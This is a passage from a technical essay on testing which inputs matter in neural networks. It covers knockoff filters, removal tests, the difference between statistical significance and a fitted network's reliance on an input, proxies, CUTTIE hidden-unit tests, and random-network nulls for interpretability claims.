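The same study tested 15,837 genes for association with cognitive impairment in 521 people. LazyVI's top ten genes by p-value included none of logistic regression's top ten. If none of the genes mattered, about 790 would still be significant in a valid 5% test.

With so many tests, an analyst may care more about the false discovery rate, which is the average share of selected inputs that have no effect. (The share counts as zero when the analyst selects nothing.) This rate can be high even when the type-I error, the chance of selecting any given irrelevant input, is low. Suppose 20 of 1,000 inputs matter and a test has 5% type-I error and 80% power. On average, it selects 16 relevant inputs and 49 irrelevant ones, so about three quarters of the selected inputs are irrelevant.

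Conversely, an irrelevant input can have more than a 10% chance of selection even when a method controls the false discovery rate at 10%. If many inputs matter, the method can select several irrelevant ones and still keep the expected proportion of false discoveries within 10%.

### Knockoffs

Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015 to control the false discovery rate. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of an input, built without using the outcome. It has the same correlations with the other inputs as the original, but adds no information about the outcome beyond what the real inputs provide. An irrelevant input should be no more useful to the network than its knockoff.

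Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, build knockoffs x̃ that satisfy

Cov(x̃) = Σ and Cov(x, x̃) = Σ − diag(s)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The numbers in s determine how much each knockoff differs from its original. For standardised inputs, Liao and colleagues set them all to twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, or to 1 if that is smaller. Independent inputs get knockoffs that are uncorrelated with them. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, s is 0.2, so each input has a correlation of 0.8 with its own knockoff. The network then has difficulty telling them apart, which costs power.

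#### A filter on individual weights

Liao and colleagues train a network on all p inputs and p knockoffs, with a cost on the absolute value of each weight. Unlike a ridge penalty, this cost can set weights to exactly zero. Their simplest procedure, the one-layer filter, works as follows:

1. Train the network at many penalty sizes. For each weight leaving an input, record the largest penalty at which the weight is still nonzero.
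2. Add up these values over all the weights leaving the input. Do the same for its knockoff.
3. Let W_j be the larger of the two totals, with a plus sign if it belongs to the real input and a minus sign if it belongs to the knockoff.
4. Find the smallest cutoff t at which the number of inputs with W_j ≤ −t is at most 10% of the number with W_j ≥ t. Select the inputs with W_j ≥ t.

For an irrelevant input, W_j should be equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many irrelevant inputs have large positive ones. If W_j is above the cutoff for 20 inputs and below the negative of the cutoff for two, about two of the 20 are probably false discoveries.

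Barber and Candès proved exact control of the false discovery rate for a stricter rule, which adds 1 to the count of negative values. Liao and colleagues leave out the 1. With a 10% target, the stricter rule selects either no inputs or at least ten, so the difference matters for short lists.

A multi-layer filter multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output, adds these products over all paths, and multiplies that input's total from step 2 by the sum. This uses the whole network, but positive and negative paths can cancel. For example, two ReLU nodes with incoming weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 represent the absolute value of x exactly. The products for the two paths sum to zero, so the filter would treat x as useless.

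A voting version repeats the training ten times on the same data and keeps the inputs that a filter selects in at least half of the runs. Another version pools the votes of both filters and requires only a quarter of them. Voting reduces the effect of random starting weights, but every run uses the same data, so an input can still be selected because of a chance association in that data.

#### Simulated false discovery rates

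The table gives results for 100 independent normal inputs and a yes-or-no outcome. The target false discovery rate was 10%. Each cell gives the false discovery rate followed by the power.

| Relevant inputs | Hidden layers | One-layer filter | Multi-layer filter | One-layer, by vote | Both filters, by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9%, 32% | 14%, 66% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| 20 | 1 | 3%, 50% | 11%, 78% | 0%, 95% | 0%, 100% |
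| 33 | 1 | 0%, 43% | 15%, 94% | 0%, 79% | 0%, 97% |
| 33 | 2 | 5%, 22% | 3%, 39% | 0%, 45% | 0%, 48% |

The voting results look excellent, but each figure comes from only ten experiments, and some are inconsistent. In the first row, the one-layer filter selects a relevant input in 32% of runs on average. If the voting runs were similar, at most 64% of the relevant inputs could receive the required half of the votes, yet the reported power is 100%. The published standard deviation of 0.88 for a false discovery rate that averages 0.09 is also impossible, because a proportion with that average cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.3.

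In other settings the method's false discovery rate exceeded its target. With three outcome classes and ten relevant inputs, the rate was 29% for both voting procedures in the table. Liao and colleagues also report rates above 10% for strongly skewed inputs. Their knockoffs match only the covariances of the inputs, so a network can distinguish a skewed input from its more symmetric copy by the shape of its distribution alone. They therefore describe their results as evidence about how well the method screens inputs, and do not claim that it guarantees control of the false discovery rate.

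They also applied the filters to 30 measurements of cell nuclei from 569 breast tumours, with a target of 1%. Each filter selected between two and 21 inputs. The seven inputs from the one-layer vote predicted the diagnosis with 98% accuracy, but accuracy cannot show how many of the seven are false discoveries.

### Selecting inputs and then testing them

In their March 2026 method, Tan and colleagues remove inputs by zeroing columns of the matrix B in front of the network, then test each remaining input. The test divides the input's column by its estimated variability, as the group test does, and adds up the squares. The reference distribution is chi-square with one degree of freedom for each row of B that survives the penalty.

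The entries of B are not unique, because the network can undo any invertible recombination of its rows. But a column of zeros stays zero after every such recombination, so the null hypothesis keeps its meaning. The same is true of the group test's null hypothesis when hidden nodes are swapped or flipped.

Tan and colleagues measured the test's power and type-I error rate with 500 bootstrap repetitions. The type-I error rate was close to 5% for most of the irrelevant inputs that survived selection. They also tested whole rows of B, which represent combinations of inputs. That test rejected a true null hypothesis in 3.1% of 1,000 repetitions, so it is somewhat conservative.

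Bootstrap samples inherit the chance associations of the dataset they come from, so this is weaker evidence than fresh simulated data would provide. The theory also assumes that the selection step eventually keeps exactly the relevant inputs, which means that every input that reaches the test has an effect and no null hypothesis is true. A false positive can occur only when selection keeps an irrelevant input, and the theory doesn't cover that case. In one simulated design, selection kept between 1% and 9% of the irrelevant inputs and dropped between 4% and 9% of the relevant ones, which never received a p-value.

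An application to Alzheimer's disease departs much further from the theory's assumptions. Tan and colleagues started with 48,157 gene measurements on 295 people, kept 192 genes by screening each one individually, and then fitted their network repeatedly. They report p-values for 64 genes that the repeated fits had in common, and 50 are below 0.05. The fitted matrices averaged about 138 nonzero rows and 139 nonzero columns, or some 19,000 entries. The theorem behind the test requires the number of entries to be small compared with the number of people, so these p-values are not trustworthy.

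### What the methods require

The group test needs only one fitted network, but the data have to determine that network's weights. The alternatives relax this condition in exchange for more computing, more data or stronger assumptions about the inputs:

| Method | Fitting | Knowledge of how the inputs are distributed | Separate test data | More weights than observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group test | One network | Not needed | No | Invalid |
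| Removal with refitting | p + 1 networks | Not needed | Yes | Possible if both fits predict well |
| LazyVI | One network and p penalised regressions | Not needed | Yes | Unproven for yes-or-no outcomes |
| Knockoffs | A network for each penalty size, repeated for voting | Needed | No | Possible with accurate knockoffs |
| Tan and colleagues | Repeated fits to choose four penalties, and a second network for the standard errors | Partly estimated by the second network | For choosing penalties | Only if selection leaves few weights |

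The group test cannot be used when a network has more weights than observations, because the data cannot determine the weights. Removal tests need only good predictions. Williamson and colleagues require each fit's prediction error, relative to the best predictor, to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of observations. That is a looser requirement than the 1/√n rate at which the error in well-determined weights shrinks. It is enough because a predictor close to the optimum loses performance only in proportion to the square of its error. A large network can meet this condition even if its individual weights have no meaning, but an analyst cannot verify a rate of convergence from one dataset.

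Knockoffs depend even less on the network. If the knockoffs are accurate, swapping an irrelevant input with its knockoff leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the coin-toss argument holds for a network of any size, even one that fits badly. A bad fit reduces power but does not create false discoveries. However, the analyst has to know the joint distribution of all the inputs or model it well. The construction that Liao and colleagues use also needs at least twice as many observations as inputs.

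### Inputs that refitting hides

All these methods test for population dependence, so they can miss an input on which the original network relies heavily. In one of Gao and colleagues' simulations, the outcome is 1.5x_1 + 1.2x_2 + x_3 plus noise, and x_1 is correlated with x_2. Suppose the correlation is 0.95 and a network has learned the formula for the outcome accurately. Raising x_1 by one unit changes its prediction by 1.5. But refitting the network without x_1 raises the coefficient on x_2 from 1.2 to about 2.6 and recovers most of the lost accuracy. The importance of x_1 is therefore only 0.22, compared with 2.25 if the inputs were independent, and x_1 could easily be non-significant in a removal test on a small sample.

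Gao and colleagues found this pattern when they predicted winter rainfall in the south-western United States from ten indices of ocean temperature. Several of the indices measure El Niño and are nearly collinear. Fixing one of these at its average made the original network's predictions much worse, whereas refitting without it did much less harm. They call the first result an overestimate, which is correct for population dependence. However, the first result is more relevant for describing the original network, and they note that substituting averages is best suited to that purpose.

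In the extreme case, two columns are identical. Removing either one doesn't reduce how well the outcome can be predicted, so both have zero importance even if together they determine the outcome. Knockoffs fail in the same way, because the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is then zero and every knockoff is identical to its original. Williamson and colleagues' definition also covers groups of inputs, so an analyst can remove both columns together and measure their joint importance. That would show that the outcome depends on the pair, but not which of the two columns the original network uses.

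## Whether a significant input is one the fitted network relies on

An analyst can find out which of two duplicate columns a fitted network relies on by changing one column, holding the weights and the other column fixed, and recording how far the predictions move. This intervention works for any input to any network. It requires no outcomes, standard errors or theory about weights, because the analyst has the whole network and can compute its response exactly.

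In the made-up network with age and smoking, switching smoking from 0 to 1 at average age raises the prediction by 1.009. Increasing age by one standard deviation from its average raises the prediction by at most 0.174, so the network relies much more on smoking. McInerney and Burke's covariate-effect plots show the average result of the same intervention over everyone in the data. An analyst can average the absolute size of each person's change so that rises and falls don't cancel.

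An analyst can also measure how much worse the predictions get when an input is scrambled. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines a fixed model's reliance on an input as its expected loss after scrambling that input, divided by its expected loss before. A ratio of 1 means that scrambling leaves the expected loss unchanged, which can happen even when the predictions change a lot. Calculating this ratio requires data on outcomes.

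### Three cases where significance and reliance differ

A linear model is enough to show why a p-value and an intervention can disagree. Let β̂ be the fitted slope of a standardised input, σ² the noise variance, and R² the share of the input's variance that the other inputs explain. The Wald statistic is approximately

W = n(1 − R²)β̂² / σ²

Changing the input reveals only β̂. The Wald statistic also depends on the sample size, the noise, and how strongly the input is correlated with the other inputs. The same is true of a network, except that its slope varies from person to person.

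The table compares three made-up cases, all with a noise standard deviation of 1. The loss ratios are for new data, assuming in the first two cases that the fitted slopes are correct.

| Case | n | Fitted slope | W | p-value | Loss ratio after scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs with a correlation of 0.95 | 100 | 0.5 each | 2.4 | 0.12 | 1.5 |
| A tiny effect | 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 25 | 0.0000006 | 1.00005 |
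| Twenty inputs, outcome pure noise | 100 | about 0.11 either way | about 1 | about 0.3 | 1 |

With the correlated inputs, each slope has a standard error of 1/√(100 × 0.0975), or 0.32, so neither is significant. But raising either input by one unit moves the prediction by half a unit, and dropping both would increase the error variance from 1 to 1.975. Testing the two slopes together gives a statistic of 97.5 against a cut-off of 5.99, so the pair clearly matters, but we can't tell from these data how the two inputs share the effect. With about 320 observations, each slope would have an 80% chance of being significant on its own.

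The same data are also compatible with slopes of 1 and 0 (p = 0.29). If the true slopes are 0.5 each, a model with slopes of 1 and 0 is hardly worse, with an error variance of 1.025, but its loss ratios are 2.9 for the first input and 1 for the second, instead of 1.5 for both. Two models can therefore be almost equally accurate and rely on different inputs. For this reason, *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) studies an input's importance across a set of good models. It also points out that, when inputs are correlated, the size of a coefficient and the effect of scrambling measure different things.

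The tiny effect has a slope of 0.005 and a standard error of 0.001. If the outcome is in thousands of dollars, a one-unit increase in the input raises the prediction by $5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about $3 to $7, so this highly significant result is good evidence that the effect is too small to matter.

In the pure-noise case, a linear regression on 20 independent inputs explains about 20% of the variance in its own training data. On average, one of the 20 inputs is significant at the 5% level, but the predictions depend on all of them. Predictions for new people have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and their squared error is about a quarter higher than that of predicting the average for everyone. Scrambling an input does not increase this error, because the input did not help predict the outcome.

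Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, fitting boosted decision trees to 20 inputs and an outcome unrelated to them. The model's predictions depended on several of the inputs, but scrambling the inputs in test data showed that none improved accuracy.

When the data are pure noise, the group test is less reliable for a neural network than for a regression. The true function is constant, so every hidden node is redundant and the test statistic no longer follows a chi-square distribution. Before testing any input, an analyst should therefore check that the network predicts held-out data better than the average outcome does.

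### What each result permits an analyst to conclude

| Group test result | About the population | About this fitted network |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Evidence that the expected outcome depends on the input when the others stay fixed, if the test's conditions hold | Predictions change with the input, perhaps by a negligible amount |
| Not significant | Little, unless the confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter | Predictions still change with the input, perhaps by a lot |

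A non-significant result limits how much the fitted network can rely on an input, but the limit can be high. A single slope is non-significant at the 5% level if it is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero. With unit noise and 100 observations, a non-significant slope can be as large as 0.20 for an independent input and 0.63 for one that has a correlation of 0.95 with another input. With a million observations and an independent input, the limit is 0.002.

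The group test sets a similar limit on the slope of a non-significant input when the inputs are independent and the network is correct, because W is then approximately n times the average squared derivative, divided by the noise variance. With two hidden nodes and 1,000 observations, a non-significant input has a typical slope below 0.08 noise standard deviations. In a large sample, non-significance therefore implies weak reliance when the inputs are independent, but this inference is unsafe when they are correlated.

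Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under fairly strict conditions, an input to a function is irrelevant in one sense exactly when it is irrelevant in the other. The outcome must equal the function's output exactly, the function must be reasonably smooth, and each input must still be able to vary when the others are fixed. Noise violates the first condition, and duplicate inputs violate the last. In one of their examples, x_1 and x_2 are duplicates and the function is half of x_1 plus half of x_2. Neither input adds information to the other, but raising x_1 from 0 to 2 while x_2 stays at 0 changes the output by 1.

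The two questions also need different confidence intervals. Molnar and colleagues note that confidence intervals for scrambling usually treat the model as fixed, which is right for describing that model. To learn about the population, an analyst has to repeat the calculation on several refitted models, because an effect that appears in one model by chance may disappear when averaged over refits.

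### Which change to make when inputs are correlated

When inputs are correlated, an analyst also has to decide what an intervention should hold fixed. In the case with a correlation of 0.95, people with the same x_2 differ in x_1 by a standard deviation of only 0.31, so raising x_1 by one unit while x_2 stays fixed produces a very unusual person. A linear model has the same slope there as anywhere else, but a network's behaviour far from the data is largely arbitrary. A step of 0.3 would be more realistic. Molnar and colleagues list this kind of extrapolation as a pitfall, but say it can be the right choice for studying how a model behaves outside the data.

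The alternative is to let x_2 move with x_1 as it does in the data. The prediction then rises by 0.5 + 0.5(0.95), or 0.975, per unit of x_1. This describes how predictions differ between people with different values of x_1, but it attributes most of x_2's effect to x_1.

Researchers have argued about this choice mainly in connection with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. An input's share is the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known. Suppose a model returns x_1, both inputs equal 1, and their correlation is 0.95. If the analyst averages over x_1's overall distribution until its value is known, x_1's share is 1 and x_2's is 0. If the analyst instead uses x_2 to estimate x_1, learning x_2 first raises the expected prediction to 0.95. The shares are then 0.525 for x_1 and 0.475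 for x_2, even though the model ignores x_2.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that the first version, called interventional, is the right one for attributing a model's output to its inputs. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the second, called observational or conditional, for risk management. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they object that the interventional version evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. The two versions are the same only when the inputs are independent.

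Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the application, and they give an example for each side:

- **Loans.** An applicant wants to know what would change a particular model's decision. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then set up to ten of each applicant's inputs to the average, starting with the most important. Ranking the inputs by interventional values lowered the predicted risk much faster than ranking them by observational values.
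- **Genes.** A biologist wants to know which genes affect a drug response, and the model is only a means to that end. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 real gene measurements and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit over the whole group.

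The applicant is asking whether the fitted network relies on an input, which requires intervening on the network rather than computing a p-value. The biologist's question is closer to one about dependence in the population. Even for that question, spreading credit over correlated genes helps in choosing which ones to investigate but doesn't establish that any one of them matters.

### Proxies can pass every test

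None of these methods shows that changing an input in the real world would change the outcome. Suppose an insurer does not record smoking but records the number of ashtrays in each home. If ashtrays have a correlation of 0.8 with smoking, and smoking raises standardised costs by 1 unit against unit noise, the best slope on ashtrays is 0.8. With 1,000 customers, its Wald statistic is about 470. A removal test or a knockoff filter would very probably select ashtrays too, and this would be correct, because ashtrays carry information that no other recorded input has. The fitted network also relies on ashtrays, even though removing them from homes would not reduce anyone's medical bills.

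Recording smoking would solve the problem only if the records were accurate. If customers under-report their smoking, ashtrays still add information, and a large enough sample will make them significant.

Burk and colleagues point out that an input's importance does not imply a causal effect. To support a causal conclusion, the analyst needs to know how the input got its values. Raskutti and colleagues show that if an experimenter assigns the input at random, the outcome is statistically unrelated to it exactly when the input has no causal effect. This result concerns the association between the input and the outcome with no other inputs held fixed. In a randomised trial, the analyst should therefore leave out of the network anything measured after treatment began, such as later blood pressure readings, because holding it fixed could mask the treatment's effect.

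### The case for the test

A defender of the group test can reply that none of this counts against it, because the test was never meant to describe the fitted network. McInerney and Burke present it as a way to get regression-style summaries from a network. In their account, the p-value is used to judge whether there is a relationship, and the covariate-effect plot shows what kind. Similarly, analysts don't use a t-test to find out whether a regression equation contains a term, because they can see that from the equation.

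The reply is fair, because the test had roughly the right error rate for the population question in five of the six simulated designs. The results for the two correlated inputs are not a failure either, because each p-value correctly reflects that the data cannot separate the two. But the reply depends on the test's conditions being met, as the test's failure in the sixth design shows.

McInerney and Burke recommend a diagram of the network that prints significant inputs and weights in black. This could easily mislead readers into thinking that the parts in black are the ones the network relies on. In the insurance diagram, the north-west indicator is not in black, although changing it changes the predictions. Shading each input by the average size of its effect on the predictions would show how much the network relies on it, and the p-values could stay in a table.

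### Planting DNA motifs in a network

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (October 2026) applies significance tests inside a network whose workings are known. It introduces a method called CUTTIE, which tests a network's hidden units instead of its inputs. The study uses networks that read DNA and predict how active it is in different cell types. It aims to find which units respond to meaningful motifs, the short DNA patterns that regulatory proteins recognise.

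For the simulation, they generated random sequences of 512 letters and 32 random motifs of eight letters each. Each motif had a 30% chance of appearing in a sequence. Sixteen of the motifs affected the outcomes, each adding 1 to one of four outcomes with unit noise. The researchers built the network by hand, with one unit to detect each motif, and connected only some of the units to the outputs. This produced four groups of eight units:

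| Group | Motif affects an outcome | Network uses the unit | Test on activations | Test on relevance scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and used | Yes | Yes | Detected | Detected |
| Real and unused | Yes | No | Detected | Left out, since relevance is zero |
| Shortcut | No | Yes | Not detected | Not detected, unless it is a proxy |
| Null | No | No | Not detected | Left out, since relevance is zero |

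A unit's activation measures how strongly it responds to a sequence. Its relevance score measures how much it contributes to each output, so the score also depends on the connections after the unit.

CUTTIE tests whether a unit's scores carry information about differences between the outcomes beyond what the other units' scores provide:

1. Use half of the data to arrange the units in a tree, with highly correlated units on the same branch.
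2. On the other half, start with the whole layer and work down towards single units. Test a branch only if the test on the larger branch containing it was significant.
3. For each test, regress the outcomes and the scores of the units in the branch on the scores of all the other units. Reject the null hypothesis if the leftover parts are correlated.
4. Use a stricter cut-off for smaller branches. A single unit among 32 needs a p-value below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016.

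The simulations covered five sample sizes from 200 to 4,000, with 200 runs at each. The chance of any false rejection in the whole tree stayed close to 5% in every scenario. In the basic scenario, power approached 100% with 2,000 or more observations. Power was lowest for single units, whose tests use the strictest cut-off. Imperfect detectors also reduced it.

Ranking the units by average score did much worse. It selected at least one wrong unit in almost every simulation and found only about half of the right ones, however large the sample. A ranking by relevance shows which units the network uses, so it cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real unit that the network also uses.

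By design, CUTTIE does not detect most shortcuts, even though the network relies on them. But someone checking a network for faults may care about shortcuts most of all. They could first switch off each unit in turn to identify the 16 that affect the outputs, then use the test on relevance scores to rule out the eight that are also informative, which would leave the eight shortcuts.

#### Proxies and duplicates inside the network

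Two further scenarios reproduce the problems of proxies and correlated inputs. In one, eight shortcuts have motifs that tend to appear alongside real ones (correlation 0.5). A test that ignores the other units is almost certain to make a false rejection in large samples, while CUTTIE's error rate stays near 5%.

With relevance scores and at least 2,000 observations, however, CUTTIE also detects four of these shortcuts. Their partners are real motifs the network does not use. The test cannot adjust for these partners because their relevance scores are zero. The shortcuts therefore carry information that no other unit in the test has, just as ashtrays do when smoking goes unrecorded. The paper counts these rejections as correct because the null hypothesis is false, but warns that a rejection does not show that a motif drives the outcome.

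In the other scenario, four pairs of real and used units have a correlation of 0.9. CUTTIE needs 2,000 observations to detect the individual units reliably, or 4,000 for relevance scores. But it finds almost every pair at every sample size, because it tests each pair together before trying to separate its members. An analyst with correlated inputs could likewise choose groups of inputs in advance and test the groups first.

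#### A trained network

CUTTIE then selected 112 of the 352 units in a trained network with 95,468 parameters that predicts how accessible zebrafish DNA is in 12 types of embryonic cell. Many of the selected first-layer units matched known motifs for proteins active in the corresponding cell types, which is encouraging because the training data contained no information about motifs. But nobody knows which units are truly relevant, so this application cannot confirm the error rate.

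The test data also came from two chromosomes that the researchers had already used to choose the best version of the network during training. The researchers kept only the 18,000 DNA windows from these chromosomes that differed most between cell types, so the results apply to unusually cell-specific DNA and not to the genome in general.

### A null model of random computation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that claims about the inside of a network need a different kind of null hypothesis. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis did not correct for running thousands of tests. The paper lists many AI interpretability methods that make a similar mistake, giving plausible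 explanations even for networks with random weights.

The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on random networks as well:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record how well the resulting explanation fits.
2. Randomise the network's weights, keep its architecture, and repeat the analysis.
3. Do this B times. The p-value is 1 plus the number of random networks with at least as good a fit, divided by B + 1.

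With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The random networks need no training, so the test is practical to run on large models.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple models that try to predict some property from a network's internal activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could predict whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. Probes can do well on randomised copies because much of the information is already in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

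A third experiment looked in Pythia-160m, a small language model, for information about where places are. Before the first layer, the representations of place names already explained about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates. Here the final layers did clearly better than random ones, so training had added some information about location.

#### How this differs from zero weights

The group test's null hypothesis is that the weights leaving one input are zero in the best network, and that the rest of that network is as good as training can make it. The randomness comes from the sample of data. The null hypothesis of random computation is that the network has learned nothing. In that case, the randomness comes from the draw of the weights, and practically none of them are zero.

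A random network therefore relies on every input, sometimes heavily. If all nine parameters of the made-up network were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the typical slope with respect to age for a non-smoker of average age would be about 0.30. In the made-up network, it is 0.079. Age would not look unusual in this comparison, even if a huge sample had shown that the weights on age are not zero. Sensitivity to an input is thus a poor statistic for this test, and the result would also depend on the scale of the random weights. A better statistic is how well the network predicts.

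Rejecting zero weights is evidence that, in the population, the outcome depends on a particular input, whereas rejecting random computation is evidence that training added something to the network that its architecture alone does not provide. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, likewise describes its random-weight models as "a matched reference, not a permutation null".

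*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes another error that random networks only partly address, which is measuring one quantity and making a claim about a different one. Its example is assuming that the network computes any information a probe can extract. Assuming that the network relies on any statistically significant input is the same kind of error.

### What researchers can test in large networks

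Most large networks violate several of the conditions for a Wald test on raw weights. In many of them, an input has no weights of its own. The zebrafish network applies the same first-layer weights at all 512 positions of a sequence, so no group of weights belongs to one position. Language models also use the same weights at every position in a text.

Removal tests are still possible with text, but correlated inputs are a severe problem there. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes that words are so predictable from their context that a measure of what each word adds may treat a word as redundant even when it contributes to the model's output.

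CUTTIE avoids the trouble with weights by treating the trained network as fixed. The units' scores are then ordinary variables, and redundant weights don't cause a problem because the test never estimates them. The paper describes a Wald test that regresses the outcomes on the scores and tests the coefficients of one group of units. The authors have not evaluated this test, and it assumes a linear relationship. But regression coefficients are well defined as long as no score is an exact combination of the others, which is a much weaker requirement than identifiable network weights.

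Researchers can also test claims about the network itself by intervening on its internal parts, but the result depends on the intervention. In a minimal example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, two internal nodes, A and B, copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Switching off either node alone changes nothing, so a researcher who removed one node at a time would conclude that neither matters. Setting either node to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which shows that the network relies on that node.

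In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out how many interventions such claims require. They define D as the average information each trial provides for distinguishing the network from the most similar one for which the claim would be false. If D is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, a test with error rate α needs at least log(1/α)/D trials on average. At the 5% level, a D of 0.01 means an average of at least 300 trials.

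Their main experiments copy the activity of a few components from one run of a network into another and check whether the output changes accordingly. They trained 30 small networks on the same task, and all reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the key information contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one, so high accuracy did not determine how a network did the task. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they established 220 of 223 claims about which components were enough to carry a piece of information.

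Many of these claims have the form "some set of at most k components is enough". Such a claim can be true and testable even when more than one set is enough. In the example with A and B, an experiment can show that one node is enough to produce the right output, although nothing in the network makes A a better answer than B.
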